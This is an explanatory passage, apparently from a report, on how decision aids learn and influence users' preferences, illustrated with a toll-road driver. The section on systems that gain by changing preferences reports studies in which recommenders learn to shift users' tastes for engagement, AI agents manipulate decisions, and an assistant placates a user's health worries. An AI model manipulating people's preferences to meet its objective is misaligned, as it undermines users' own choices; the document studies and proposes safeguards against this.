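O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, make a stronger case for stability. Earlier studies usually compared the share of people who chose the safer option with the share whose valuations favoured it, and treated any difference as a sign of unstable preferences. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that the shares can differ even when preferences are stable, if one method is noisier. Suppose a driver values the time a toll road saves at slightly more than the 6-pound toll. The driver might pay the toll on 80% of trips but name a maximum toll above 6 pounds only 55% of the time, because naming a figure is harder. Both percentages are above half, so one stable value can produce both.

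O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this idea to 323 past experiments. Under their strictest assumptions about noise and differences between people, stable preferences require only that people favor the safer option more than 50% of the time under both methods, or less than 50% under both. The two methods gave results on opposite sides of 50% in 45% of the experiments, but sampling error could not explain this in only 20% of the experiments. Under their weakest assumptions, they could reject stable preferences in 3%.

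However, failing to reject stability is weak evidence for it when so many results would pass the test. O'Donoghue and colleagues also had data from two recent studies in which the same people made choices and gave valuations. They sorted the data into 84 groups, each built around one valuation task, and compared each person's valuation with that person's own choices. Assuming that preferences and noise are normally distributed, they rejected stability in 77% or 82% of the groups, depending on the estimation method. Some of these rejections may come from the normality assumption, because the valuations were not symmetric around their average.

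About half the groups were more cautious in their choices than in their valuations, and the rest were less cautious. People tended to be more cautious in their choices when they compared a sure amount with a lottery that had two possible results, and more cautious in their valuations when the lottery had three. An aid therefore needs both choices and valuations from the same driver, for the same kind of decision, because it can't correct the driver's stated values by subtracting a standard amount.

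### When a new option changes the ranking of the old ones

An option's value can also appear to change because of the other options on offer. In *Rational inference of relative preferences*, Srivastava and Schrater discuss Luce and Raiffa's example of a diner who chooses salmon over steak, then switches to steak when the waiter mentions that the restaurant also has frog legs. No fixed pair of values for salmon and steak can explain both choices.

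Srivastava and Schrater suggest that the menu gives the diner information. In their example, the diner has learned to prefer salmon in cheap restaurants, where its relative desirability is 0.7 and that of steak is 0.3. In good restaurants, these values are reversed. If p is the probability that this restaurant is cheap, the desirability of salmon is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p). The diner should switch to steak if seeing frog legs on the menu lowers p below one half.

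They conclude that a theory of choice has to give up fixed utilities for options, but fixed utilities for outcomes can still explain this example. The diner may always prefer a good steak to salmon and salmon to a burnt steak, with the frog legs changing only how likely a good steak seems. Likewise, a driver who switches to a toll road after seeing a sign for a new express lane may have taken the sign as a warning of heavy traffic. An aid that records what the driver expected can then keep the same value function v.

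The attraction effect is harder to explain this way. Market researchers study it by adding a third product that is similar to one of the first two but clearly worse, which makes people more likely to choose the better of the two similar products. Suppose a driver is choosing between a free road and a toll road that saves 15 minutes for 6 pounds. A second toll road then opens that saves only 12 minutes and costs 7 pounds, so almost nobody should choose it. If the driver's utilities are fixed and the errors don't depend on which roads are available, the new road can take trips away from the first toll road but can't add any to it.

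The designer can test for the effect by showing the inferior road on randomly chosen trips, but an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the use of the first toll road requires about 390 trips with each set of roads. One driver making two trips a day would take more than a year to supply them, so the designer would have to combine many drivers' choices.

Designers also can't assume that every change of context matters. *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model* tested a theory that people judge an amount by its rank among other amounts they have come across. Changing the ranks did not change which options people chose or how strongly they preferred them. But people valued identical gambles differently when the description suggested a real-life setting. A driver's answers to abstract questions about money and chance may therefore be a poor guide to their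 choices on the road.

### How long attitudes to risk last

All these experiments changed the question within a short period, so they don't show whether values last for months. Most of the evidence on that concerns people's willingness to take risks. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures of this willingness to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Some were questionnaires about attitudes, some were tasks such as choosing between lotteries, and some asked about risky activities such as smoking and gambling. Six months later, 109 participants took the tests again.

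The tasks barely agreed with one another. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.20 between two questionnaires. The correlation between tasks and questionnaires was 0.06. Still, the questionnaires had enough in common for Frey and colleagues to calculate a general score for each person, called R, which was also related to the risky activities people reported. According to a University of Basel summary, R accounts for 61% of the variation that the statistical model explains and was highly reliable over the six months.

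This is good evidence that some part of a person's attitude to risk lasts. But a reliable score means only that people stay in roughly the same order, so someone more daring than average in spring is still more daring than average in autumn. Each person's own attitude can still change. If every driver's value of time fell by 20 pence, their order would stay the same, but an aid that had learned a value of 50 pence for one of them would now give bad advice on the 6-pound toll.

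The weak agreement between tasks is a bigger problem for an aid that learns in one setting and advises in another. An estimate of how a driver feels about the risk of a traffic jam may be little help in predicting what insurance that driver would want, even if their attitudes to both stay the same.

### Separate values for separate contexts

If a person's values depend on the context, the aid can estimate them separately for each context. In the opening example, keeping one v for workdays and another for weekends recovers the missing 6 pounds a week. However, each estimate then has less data. With one trip a day, an aid collects 20 trips in under three weeks, but 20 weekend trips take ten weeks. If the driver's values also depend on whether it is raining, the aid has four contexts to learn, and rainy weekends may be rare.

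A designer can reduce this problem by starting both estimates from the same value and letting them move apart as evidence builds up. The aid behaves almost as if there were one value until it has enough data to recommend different roads on Friday and Saturday. But the designer still has to think of recording the day of the week.

### Giving more weight to recent choices

If values drift, old choices become misleading. Suppose that each evening the aid makes a rough estimate of v from that day's choices. Exponential weighting combines this daily reading with the existing estimate:

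new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × today's reading.

With a weight a of 0.1, today's reading counts for 10% of the estimate, yesterday's for 9%, the day before's for 8.1%, and so on. The estimate retains a fraction a/(2 − a) of the noise variance. If v changes suddenly, the estimate still lacks a fraction (1 − a)ⁿ of the change after n readings.

| | a = 0.1 | a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of noise variance that remains | 5% | 18% |
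| Readings needed to absorb 90% of a change | 22 | 7 |
| Typical error if v is constant and each reading is typically off by 20 pence | 4.6 pence | 8.4 pence |

If the driver starts a new job, the larger weight lets the aid catch up in one week instead of three, but it also makes the estimate fluctuate nearly twice as much when nothing has changed.

A model with a drifting parameter makes this choice less arbitrary. It assumes that v changes by a small random amount each day and estimates the typical size of these changes from the data. If that size and the noise in the readings are constant, the best weight settles at a fixed number. When readings are typically off by 20 pence, the best weight is 0.1 if v typically changes by about 2 pence a day, and 0.3 if it changes by about 7 pence. Changes of 7 pence a day would typically add up to almost 40 pence in a month, which seems implausible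 for a commuter's value of time. The smaller weight is therefore more sensible for gradual drift, and the aid can use a change-point test to detect sudden changes, such as those caused by a new job. However, a false alarm from the test makes the aid throw away good data.

Recency weighting can make advice worse if the real cause is context. For the driver with values of 60 pence on workdays and 20 pence at weekends, perfectly accurate daily readings and a weight of 0.3 give estimates of about 56 pence on Friday evening, 45 pence on Saturday evening and 38 pence on Sunday evening. The aid therefore wrongly recommends the toll road on both weekend days and the free road on Monday. With a weight of 0.1, the estimate never falls below 45 pence, so the aid is wrong only at the weekend. The higher weight gives worse advice because each estimate is based on days that have already ended, so the low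 weekend readings have more effect on Monday's recommendation.

### People who are finding out what they like

Someone's choices can also change because they have learned about their own tastes. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Adaptive Utility*, observed that decision theory normally lets people revise their probabilities in the light of new information but not their utilities. They proposed treating both in the same way. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential decision making with adaptive utility*, defines adaptive utility as an average over the preferences a person might turn out to have:

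adaptive utility of r = Σ P(θ) × U(r | θ).

Here r is an outcome, and θ, which Houlding calls the state of mind, stands for one possible set of preferences. Experience changes the probabilities P(θ) and therefore the adaptive utility, while the person's true preferences stay the same.

Suppose a new toll road takes as long as a driver's usual route and costs 3 pounds more, but is much quieter. The driver has never used a quiet road and thinks it equally likely that the quiet is worth 5 pounds a trip or nothing. For a single trip, the average benefit is 2.50 pounds, which is less than the extra cost. But if the driver has ten trips to make, trying the road once is worthwhile. The driver loses 50 pence on average on the first trip, but has an even chance of gaining 2 pounds on each of the other nine. The expected gain over the ten trips is 9 − 0.50, or 8.50 pounds.

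Half of such drivers will pay once and never again. Their plan is sensible and their underlying values stay fixed, but an aid that assumes people know their own values would treat the switch as a mistake or a sudden change of taste. The sign of such a plan is a short period of trying something new, followed by steady choices.

Adaptive utility requires more information than the other remedies. The aid needs a list of the tastes the driver might discover and a probability for each, and it has to plan several trips ahead. It also needs a common scale for comparing value across those tastes. Money provides one in the example. Without it, it would be harder to say whether a quiet road matters more to a driver who turns out to love quiet than a fast road does to one who turns out not to care about quiet.

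Cyert and DeGroot thought their theory could also explain fads, but Houlding argues that fads more likely come from real changes in taste, which call for a model of evolving utility. One such model, by Witsenhausen, assumes that current preferences will last and revises them whenever a new decision comes up. Most adaptive aids do the same in practice. This avoids having to predict how tastes will change, but Houlding notes that it can lead to early commitments that are hard to reverse. For example, an aid that has recorded a driver paying tolls all winter might recommend an annual pass shortly before the driver comes to prefer the slower, toll-free road.

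### Which of the conflicting choices should count

Even a perfect account of why someone's choices conflict doesn't determine what the aid should recommend. Suppose a driver can pay a toll to save 15 minutes. The driver always pays if the toll is below 4 pounds, never pays if it is above 8 pounds, and in between pays only when the screen lists the toll road first. At 6 pounds, the aid has records of the driver both paying and refusing, and more data of this kind won't settle which to follow.

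In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose a cautious standard. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the ancillary conditions. These are features, such as the order of a list, that can affect a choice without affecting what the options are worth. By this standard, the toll road is better for the driver when it costs less than 4 pounds and worse when it costs more than 8. Between those tolls, neither road counts as better. The choices therefore show only that v, the value of a minute, is between 27 and 53 pence.

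The proposal avoids guessing what the driver is thinking, but it gives no advice in the cases where the driver is least consistent and might most want help. The word "never" is also a problem when people make random errors. If the driver misses the turning once when the toll is 2 pounds, the strict rule no longer ranks the toll road above the free road, even at that price. An aid would have to estimate the error rate first and ignore conflicts that errors can explain. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options, for example by misreading the toll.

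Other economists go further and try to recover the preferences a person would have without errors. On this view, the aid should work out what the driver would choose with full information, complete attention and perfect self-control. Evans and colleagues' program, which inferred that a diner preferred the vegetarian cafe despite eating more doughnuts, has a similar aim. This approach has the advantage of giving a definite answer even when choices conflict.

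Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, when psychology gives no reason to think that such an agent exists. Even someone who made no reasoning mistakes might have preferences that depend on context. The driver with different values for workdays and weekends may know exactly how long each road takes and have made no mistake. An aid that "corrected" one of the two values would replace the driver's preferences with its designer's.

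The interviews at the end of Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment give some support both to the view that preference reversals are mistakes and to the view that they reflect what people really feel. The experimenter spoke to 11 of the men who had chosen the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. He pointed out the conflict and argued more and more directly that they should change their answers. If necessary, he explained how someone could exploit them by selling them the long shot at their own high price, exchanging it for the safer bet, and then buying the safer bet back for less. Six men changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more after this explanation, which suggests that they saw the conflict as a mistake, though some may have given in to pressure. The other two insisted that all their answers reflected their true feelings.

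The objection by Infante and colleagues is strongest when the person sees a good reason for the difference. If the driver says that being late matters more on a workday, the aid should keep two values and correct neither. Removing errors is easiest to justify when the mistake concerns a fact the aid can check, such as how many minutes the toll road saves. The effect of list order fits neither case. The driver will probably agree that the order shouldn't matter, but may still be unable to say whether 6 pounds is too much. The aid can then put the roads in random order and show the cost and time of each, but it has no basis for picking one value between 27 and 53 pence.

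## How recommendations change the choices the aid learns from

An aid's advice changes some of the choices it later learns from. Suppose it recommends the toll road and the driver pays the toll partly because of the recommendation. The aid records the payment as evidence that the driver values time highly, so its estimate of v rises. It then recommends the toll road more often, and the driver pays more often. The aid's predictions improve, although it has learned nothing new about what the driver values.

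Davis and colleagues wrote in 1975 that ADDAM adapts to the operator's behaviour, and that its advice may also change that behaviour.

### How an estimate confirms itself

Suppose a driver values a minute at exactly 40 pence, the break-even point for a 6-pound toll that saves 15 minutes. Without advice, the driver pays on half of all trips. The aid now recommends the toll road every morning. On half of the mornings the driver follows the recommendation without thinking, and on the other half the driver chooses as before. The share of trips on which the driver pays is then

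0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%.

If a logit model has an error scale of 1 pound and doesn't account for the advice, its estimate of v is the value that makes a payment 75% likely. This requires 15v − 6 = ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10, so the estimate is about 0.47.

If the aid had recommended the free road instead, the same driver would have paid on 25% of trips, and the model's estimate of v would have been about 0.33. Either recommendation would have seemed correct, and the aid's predictions would have been right 75% of the time, compared with 50% without advice.

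The error can be much larger for a driver who disagrees with the advice. The table assumes that every driver follows half of the recommendations regardless of preference.

| True value of a minute | Pays without advice | Pays when the aid recommends the toll road | Estimate of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.20 | 5% | 52% | 0.41 |
| £0.30 | 18% | 59% | 0.42 |
| £0.40 | 50% | 75% | 0.47 |
| £0.60 | 95% | 98% | 0.65 |

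All the estimates are above 40 pence, so the aid keeps recommending the toll road to everyone. A driver who follows at least half of the recommendations, whichever road they prefer, will take the toll road at least half the time. At this toll, the model can therefore never rate the other road as better, however many trips it records.

### Three reasons for following advice

People may follow a recommendation to save effort. Suppose comparing roads takes attention worth 50 pence to a driver who believes the recommendation is right four times out of five. If a mistake would cost 1 pound, checking gains only 20 pence on average, so it makes sense to accept the recommendation, but if a mistake would cost 5 pounds, checking gains 1 pound and is worth the effort. An accepted recommendation is weak evidence about the driver's values because it suggests only that the driver didn't expect a large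 loss.

Over-reliance means trusting the aid more than its record justifies. Checking the advice seems pointless to the driver who thinks it is right 99% of the time, even when a mistake would cost 5 pounds. If the advice is actually right only 70% of the time, checking would save 1.50 pounds on average.

Advice can also change the driver's values. After a month on the toll road, the driver may care more about arriving early and would pay the toll even without a recommendation.

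Taking the advice away helps tell these causes apart. A driver who was saving effort should return to the old pattern at once, while one whose values have changed should not. Over-reliance is harder to recognise, because people can adopt an aid's mistakes as their own beliefs. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people classified tissue samples with help from an AI that was always wrong about one kind of sample. They saw ten samples of this kind with the AI's recommendations, then five without them. The researchers expected people to keep making the AI's errors after the recommendations stopped, as Vicente and Matute had found earlier. They report that a warning about AI error reduced this effect. A driver who keeps paying after the advice stops may likewise have picked up a false belief about the time saved. The aid can test for this by giving the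 correct figure.

Asking people whether the advice influenced them is less reliable. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people in which interacting with biased AI systems made people's own judgements more biased. The effect was stronger than when people interacted with each other, and participants were often unaware of it. They judged things such as the emotions in faces rather than choosing between options, so the results show how errors spread but not how values change.

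### The remote-vehicle experiment

In a 1977 experiment with a simulated remotely piloted vehicle, Steeb and colleagues measured how advice affects prediction. Eight Air National Guard members, four of them pilots, guided the vehicle past pairs of obstacles. Each time, they chose one of the six combinations of information and control described earlier.

These choices were often close. One sample display offered 20 points for getting past the obstacles and a penalty of 5 for failing. Operators gave up 3 points for full information and 4 for steering. An operator who did both had a 90% chance of success, for an expected score of 10.5. If the operator got no information and let the autopilot steer, the chance of success was 63% and no points were deducted, for an expected score of 10.75. This calculation ignores that information also made the autopilot more reliable at the next obstacles, which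 could reverse the ranking.

Each operator completed four 55-minute runs of about 120 decisions each. In two runs, the program used attribute weights learned from the operator's choices. In the other two, it gave all attributes weights of equal size, negative for costs. The program displayed recommendations in one run of each kind, and the order of the runs varied between operators. The operators knew that they would receive recommendations in two runs but not how the program produced them. They could earn a bonus of up to $4 an hour, depending on their scores.

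The table shows the percentage of choices that the program predicted correctly.

| | Equal weights, no advice | Equal weights, advice | Learned weights, no advice | Learned weights, advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information and control together | 34.6 | 44.9 | 44.6 | 55.7 |
| Information only | 58.3 | 70.5 | 65.3 | 76.4 |
| Control only | 73.2 | 76.1 | 71.3 | 82.9 |

Advice raised the prediction rate for the full combination by about 11 percentage points with learned weights and by about 10 with equal weights. The equal weights never changed, so the increase with them can't have come from learning more about the operators. Steeb and colleagues attributed both increases to operators accepting the recommendations.

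These results could arise even if operators accepted only a small share of the advice regardless of preference. If they did so on 20% of decisions, the rate of correct predictions with learned weights would rise from 44.6% to 0.20 + 0.80 × 44.6%, or 55.7%. With equal weights, doing so on 16% of decisions would produce the observed increase. Better prediction when operators receive advice is therefore weak evidence that the utilities are right.

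The runs without advice provide better evidence for the learned weights. In those runs, the learned weights predicted 44.6% of the combinations, compared with 34.6% for equal weights and 17% for random guessing. The advantage came from the information choices, since equal weights did slightly better on control choices. Operators seemed to accept recommendations for control choices only when the learned weights produced them. Those recommendations may have suited the operators better, but acceptance doesn't show that a recommendation was good.

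Task scores did not improve significantly with either kind of advice. Steeb and colleagues found this understandable, because the learned model was designed to reproduce the operator's strategy rather than maximise the score. The operators seemed to put too much weight on steering for themselves and on the autopilot's future reliability, so advice based on their weights would have repeated both mistakes.

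Operators who stayed closest to the recommendations got the highest scores, which Steeb and colleagues interpreted as a reduction in random error. But the experiment didn't assign people to follow the advice closely or loosely, so better operators may simply have been more consistent. With only eight people, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement in scores.

After the runs, the operators rated imaginary combinations of the four attributes from 0 to 100. The weights implied by these ratings had an average correlation of 0.46 with the learned weights. This somewhat supports the learned weights, but the operators had already completed two runs with advice, which could have influenced their ratings too.

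### Ratings that move towards a prediction

Seeing a prediction can also bias people's answers when they are asked how much they like something. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, showed 206 people the same episode of a television comedy. Most also saw a false prediction that they would rate it either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5.

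| When and how people saw the prediction | Average rating after 1.5 | Average rating after 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before watching | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After watching | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before watching, from a system "in its early stages of development" | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction gave an average rating of 3.22. The difference in the last row was not statistically significant, so the effect depended partly on trust in the system. The timing of the prediction made no significant difference. This suggests that the prediction affected how people chose a rating, because a number shown after the episode can't have changed how much they enjoyed it.

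In a second study, the researchers raised or lowered some predictions from a real recommender system by 1.5 points. In a third, 61 people rated jokes after seeing predictions shifted by up to 1.5 points. On average, ratings moved by 0.35 points for each point of shift. The published version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), describes this effect as continuous and linear.

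A pull of this size makes a recommender system look more accurate than it is. Suppose someone would rate a joke 3 on their own, but the system shows them a prediction of 4. With the average pull, they rate the joke 3.35, so the system measures an error of 0.65 instead of 1. If the system then learns the person's taste from that rating, its next predictions will be biased upwards.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) measured how people rated good and harmful options in financial and emotional decisions before and after they talked to AI agents. Some of the agents tried to manipulate them, but people rated these agents similarly to the others. User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether an aid is steering people.

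*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a change that is more likely to involve real preferences. The researchers assigned people to different kinds of conversation with an AI for 28 days. Among those assigned to personal conversations, the share who preferred an AI to a human for discussing personal matters rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. Among those assigned to other topics, it went from 20.2% to 19.0%. The difference remained after controlling for people's initial preferences. People may have discovered that they liked these conversations, or they may have grown used to them. The study took its final measurement on the last day, so it doesn't show how long the change would last without further use.

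### Separating the advice from the preference

An aid should record every recommendation it shows and whether the person saw it before choosing. This is cheap, but a record of advice doesn't reveal how much of the choice was due to it. If the aid always recommends the toll road and the driver pays on 75% of trips at 6 pounds, several explanations fit equally well:

| Share of recommendations followed regardless | Value of a minute |
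|---|---|
| 0% | £0.47 |
| 50% | £0.40 |
| 70% | £0.29 |

The designer can include acceptance in the model. If f is the share of recommendations that the driver follows regardless, and q is the logit probability of paying without advice, then

P(pays when the aid recommends the toll road) = f + (1 − f)q.

This equation has two unknowns, so the aid needs data from trips with different advice. Suppose it picks the recommendation at random. When it recommends the free road, the driver pays with probability (1 − f)q. If the driver pays on 75% of trips after a toll-road recommendation and 25% after a free-road recommendation, f is the difference, 50%. Then q is 0.25/0.50, or 50%, which gives the correct value of 40 pence a minute.

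An aid that randomises its advice will sometimes recommend the road it estimates to be worse. If it estimates that the toll road is worth 75 pence more, a free-road recommendation that changes the driver's choice half the time costs the driver about 38 pence on average. When the toll falls to 2 pounds, the same recommendation costs about 2.38 pounds. It is therefore better to randomise only when the roads are close in value and the driver has agreed to it. Estimating f also takes many trips, and after 50 with each recommendation, the 95% margin of error in this example is still about 17 percentage points.

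A less intrusive method is to hide the recommendation on randomly chosen trips. This measures q directly without giving bad advice, but the driver loses help on those trips and the data accumulate slowly. If a driver makes ten trips a week and one in five is unaided, it takes ten weeks to collect 20 unaided choices. The aid should not choose these trips based on its confidence, because the driver might behave differently on easy and hard choices.

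People may repeat an aid's errors after it is removed, so even their unaided choices can reflect earlier advice. Davis and colleagues avoided this at the start of their main trial by basing the advice in the fourth session on utilities learned in earlier sessions without advice. An aid in long-term use can also keep such a baseline, but the baseline becomes less useful if the driver's values gradually change.

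Alternatively, the aid can ask for a choice before it shows the recommendation. The first answer is evidence about v, and any later switch is evidence about the influence of the advice. But the driver then has to compare the roads on every trip, which removes one benefit of the aid. Drivers may also answer carelessly at first because they know help is coming, or stick to their first answer out of pride. Asking on only a sample of trips, well before the junction, keeps the burden low.

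Correcting the data afterwards is harder. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* tested an algorithm that adjusted ratings known to be biased and found the approach "very problematic", probably because the bias differs between people and items. A single value of f for all drivers and tolls could fail for the same reason. Changing how recommendations are displayed can reduce the bias before it enters the data. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) found that graphical recommendations distorted ratings less than numerical ones, but that no design removed the distortion completely.

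### Systems that gain by changing preferences

These remedies help an aid estimate the driver's present values, but its advice may have produced those values. A program that plans ahead may even do better on its objective by changing them, without any designer intending it.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used simulated users to show that a recommender system can learn to change people's tastes. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, which allowed the system to get more engagement from them. A system that maximised long-term engagement learned to move users towards those tastes. A system that considered only the next choice also did so, but to a lesser degree.

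To measure unwanted influence, the researchers used the preference changes that occurred under random recommendations as an estimate of how users' preferences would have changed anyway. They then trained another long-term system whose recommendations also had to score well when judged by users' initial preferences and by the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. The table gives average totals, where higher is better.

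| How the researchers valued what users chose | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term with the added goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| By users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By their preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term system looks best when judged by the preferences it helped create, and worst by the other two standards. The added goals reduced engagement by about 30%. The researchers set up the simulation so that the system would benefit from changing preferences, so it shows that the incentive can exist but not how common it is. Random recommendations are also only a rough substitute for having no recommender system.

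A toll-road aid could face the same incentive. The earlier toll road that charges 10 pounds to save 20 minutes is worth 4 pounds less than the free road at 30 pence a minute and 2 pounds more at 60 pence. Suppose a driver starts with the lower value but gets used to the speed after two trips on the toll road, and has the higher value from then on. Over 20 trips, the result of always recommending it, if the driver always follows, depends on which values we use:

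| Values used to judge the trips | Total compared with the free road |
|---|---|
| Those the driver holds on each trip | £28 |
| The original values | −£80 |
| The final values | £40 |

An aid that maximises satisfaction trip by trip would therefore make the driver more impatient.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compared eight possible goals for a system that can influence the preferences it serves. All eight either allowed undesirable influence or were too cautious. For example, serving only a person's original values can lock those values in. If the aid learned the driver's values while the driver had a stressful job, it would keep recommending toll roads after the driver had changed jobs and stopped caring about saving a few minutes. Retraining doesn't always solve this, because the system may have kept the person's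 preferences from changing in the meantime.

Serving a person's original values can also lead to a result the person dislikes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

Their most cautious proposal allows a system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person might come to hold. For the driver whose value of a minute could be 30 or 60 pence, the aid could recommend paying up to 6 pounds to save 20 minutes. Between 6 and 12 pounds, paying is worthwhile at 60 pence a minute but not at 30, so if the driver would otherwise take the free road, the aid could not recommend paying. This protects the driver from being talked into a new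 taste, but it also rules out advice the driver might later be grateful for. In some of the researchers' examples, the only policy that passed this test was to do nothing.

### When the person approves of the change

A change in a person's values is not necessarily a fault if the person endorses it. Carroll and colleagues point out that some systems, such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots, are meant mainly to influence people. A driver who tries quiet roads on the aid's advice and finds she likes them has gained something, and the advice may only have revealed a taste she already had.

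A person's later approval doesn't prove that the advice was good, because the advice may have produced the approval too. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about health makes her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with her diet, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

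The same pattern of choices can come from helpful or harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues show that changing the story behind one of their examples, without changing its mathematics, can make the influence seem desirable. To judge the influence, we therefore need to know how it changed the driver's choices. It is easier to defend if the driver had accurate information, knew that the aid might affect their habits, and could easily have returned to their old ones, and harder to defend if the aid hid the cheaper road or its owner earned a share of the tolls.

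It also matters whether the driver wants their values to change. Someone who wants help to become less anxious about being late has invited a change in how much they value time, while someone who installed the aid to save money has not. If the second driver is paying more tolls six months later and says they are happy with that, the aid can show the original estimate, the current one and the advice it gave in between. The driver can then choose which estimate to use, and the aid should not recommend either.

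## Testing whether the aid improves decisions

Researchers have used four measures of whether an aid helps, apart from users' satisfaction, which advice can distort. For example, after an aid has advised some drivers for three months, researchers can check how well it predicts the choices the drivers make without its advice, how consistently they choose, how quickly they choose, and how much time and money they end up with.

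| Measure | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of unaided choices | The program has learned the person's decision policy in the situations tested | Whether that policy serves the person |
| Consistency | One rule fits the person's choices | Whether the rule is a good one |
| Speed | The person makes or enters decisions faster | Whether the decisions are as good as before |
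| Outcomes by an independent standard | The person gets better results | Which part of the aid produced them |

An outcome standard is independent if its calculation doesn't use the aid's own estimates. The other three measures can all look good even when the decisions are bad. For example, a driver can be predictable, consistent and quick while paying 6 pounds every morning for a road that saves much less time than they think.

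### Nine students in 1974

Weisbrod, Davis and colleagues recruited nine male students from two colleges for the fishing-fleet task. Each student had three 90-minute training sessions while ADDAM learned his utilities. In a fourth session, three students worked without advice, three received recommendations with no explanation, and three received recommendations after hearing that these were based on their own earlier choices.

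The program predicted 97%, 97% and 95% of the sensors that the three unaided students placed. These figures are incomplete because they leave out squares where the program predicted a sensor and the student placed none, the mistake that had spoiled the pilot study.

The students' instructions also made their choices easier to predict. Written rules told them to use an iceberg sensor where the chance of an iceberg was low and a "something" sensor where it was high. Similar rules covered the trawler and its net. The students mainly had to decide what counted as low or high. In the sample intelligence report, a cut-off of 30% determines the choice of sensor in six of the seven squares. A program that had the rules and a cut-off could have made most of these predictions without using utilities. The result shows that ADDAM could learn such rules from choices, but it is weak evidence about what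 the students valued.

The researchers also compared the learned utilities with the students' own statements. After the third session, before anyone had received advice, they asked each student for the probability of an iceberg at which he would switch from an "iceberg" sensor to a "something" sensor. They used his learned utilities to calculate the probability at which the two sensors had equal expected utility. One student said 48%, and the calculation gave an average of 46%. Across all nine students, the correlation between the stated and calculated probabilities was 0.82.

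With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.34 to 0.96. The correlation also depends heavily on the two students who gave the highest figures, and falls to about 0.50 without them. Guessing 30% for everyone, which was the answer five of the nine students gave, would have been wrong by 5.9 percentage points on average, compared with 5.7 for ADDAM. But ADDAM correctly identified the two students with the highest cut-offs and the one with the lowest, which a single guess for everyone can't do. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the program could detect differences between people, at least in how they applied the word "high".

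To measure consistency, the researchers added up every change the program made to a student's utilities during the fourth session.

| Group | Total change for each student | Average number of position reports |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 81, 90, 138 | 32.0 |
| Advice without an explanation | 13, 119, 199 | 38.7 |
| Advice with an explanation | 0, 14, 25 | 41.3 |

Only the students who knew where the advice came from were steadier as a group. Those who received unexplained advice averaged 110, slightly above the unaided students' 103, and differed widely from one another. The researchers compared the informed students with the other six using a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction, and reported a probability of 0.048 that chance alone would produce such a result. A two-sided test gives about 0.10.

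Weisbrod, Davis and colleagues pointed out that the total means something different once advice appears on the screen. In the fourth session, the program's predictions were also its recommendations, so a total of zero means that the student always did what the program recommended.

### Twelve reservists in 1975

Davis and colleagues ran a larger trial with twelve men aged 23 to 44 from naval reserve units. After three training sessions, they randomly divided the men into two groups of six, and only one group received advice in the fourth session. That group also heard how the program produced its recommendations, so the trial can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the explanation.

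The main measure was the average deviation from maximum expected utility:

deviation = (1/N) × Σ |EU(recommended) − EU(taken)|.

N is the number of recommendations. For the unaided men, the program calculated recommendations but did not display them.

| | Unaided | Aided |
|---|---|---|
| Each man's deviation, in order | 33, 127, 306, 607, 1,013, 5,397 | 1, 12, 18, 48, 65, 109 |
| Mean deviation | 1,247 | 42 |
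| Median deviation | 457 | 33 |
| Average number of position reports | 47 | 61 |

On average, unaided men deviated 30 times as much as aided men, but one man's score of 5,397 makes up 72% of the unaided total. The other five unaided men average about 417, which is ten times the aided mean. The difference remained statistically significant when the researchers used logarithms to reduce the influence of extreme scores. However, the best unaided man did better than three of the six aided men.

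The averages also combine scores on different scales, because the program calculated each man's deviation using his own learned utilities. If it assigned one man much larger utilities than another, the same disagreement would give him a larger score. The score of 5,397 may therefore reflect that man's learned utilities as much as his choices.

### Why accepting the advice improved the score

The program calculated the deviations from the same utilities it used to make the recommendations, so anyone who accepted every recommendation would show zero deviation, however bad the advice was.

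Suppose an aid estimates that a driver values a minute at 45 pence, but the true figure is 30 pence. The toll road costs 6 pounds and saves 15 minutes, so it is worth 75 pence more than the free road by the aid's estimate. The deviation is 0.75 if the driver takes the free road and zero if the driver follows the advice and pays. But paying is a loss of 1.50 pounds by the driver's own values.

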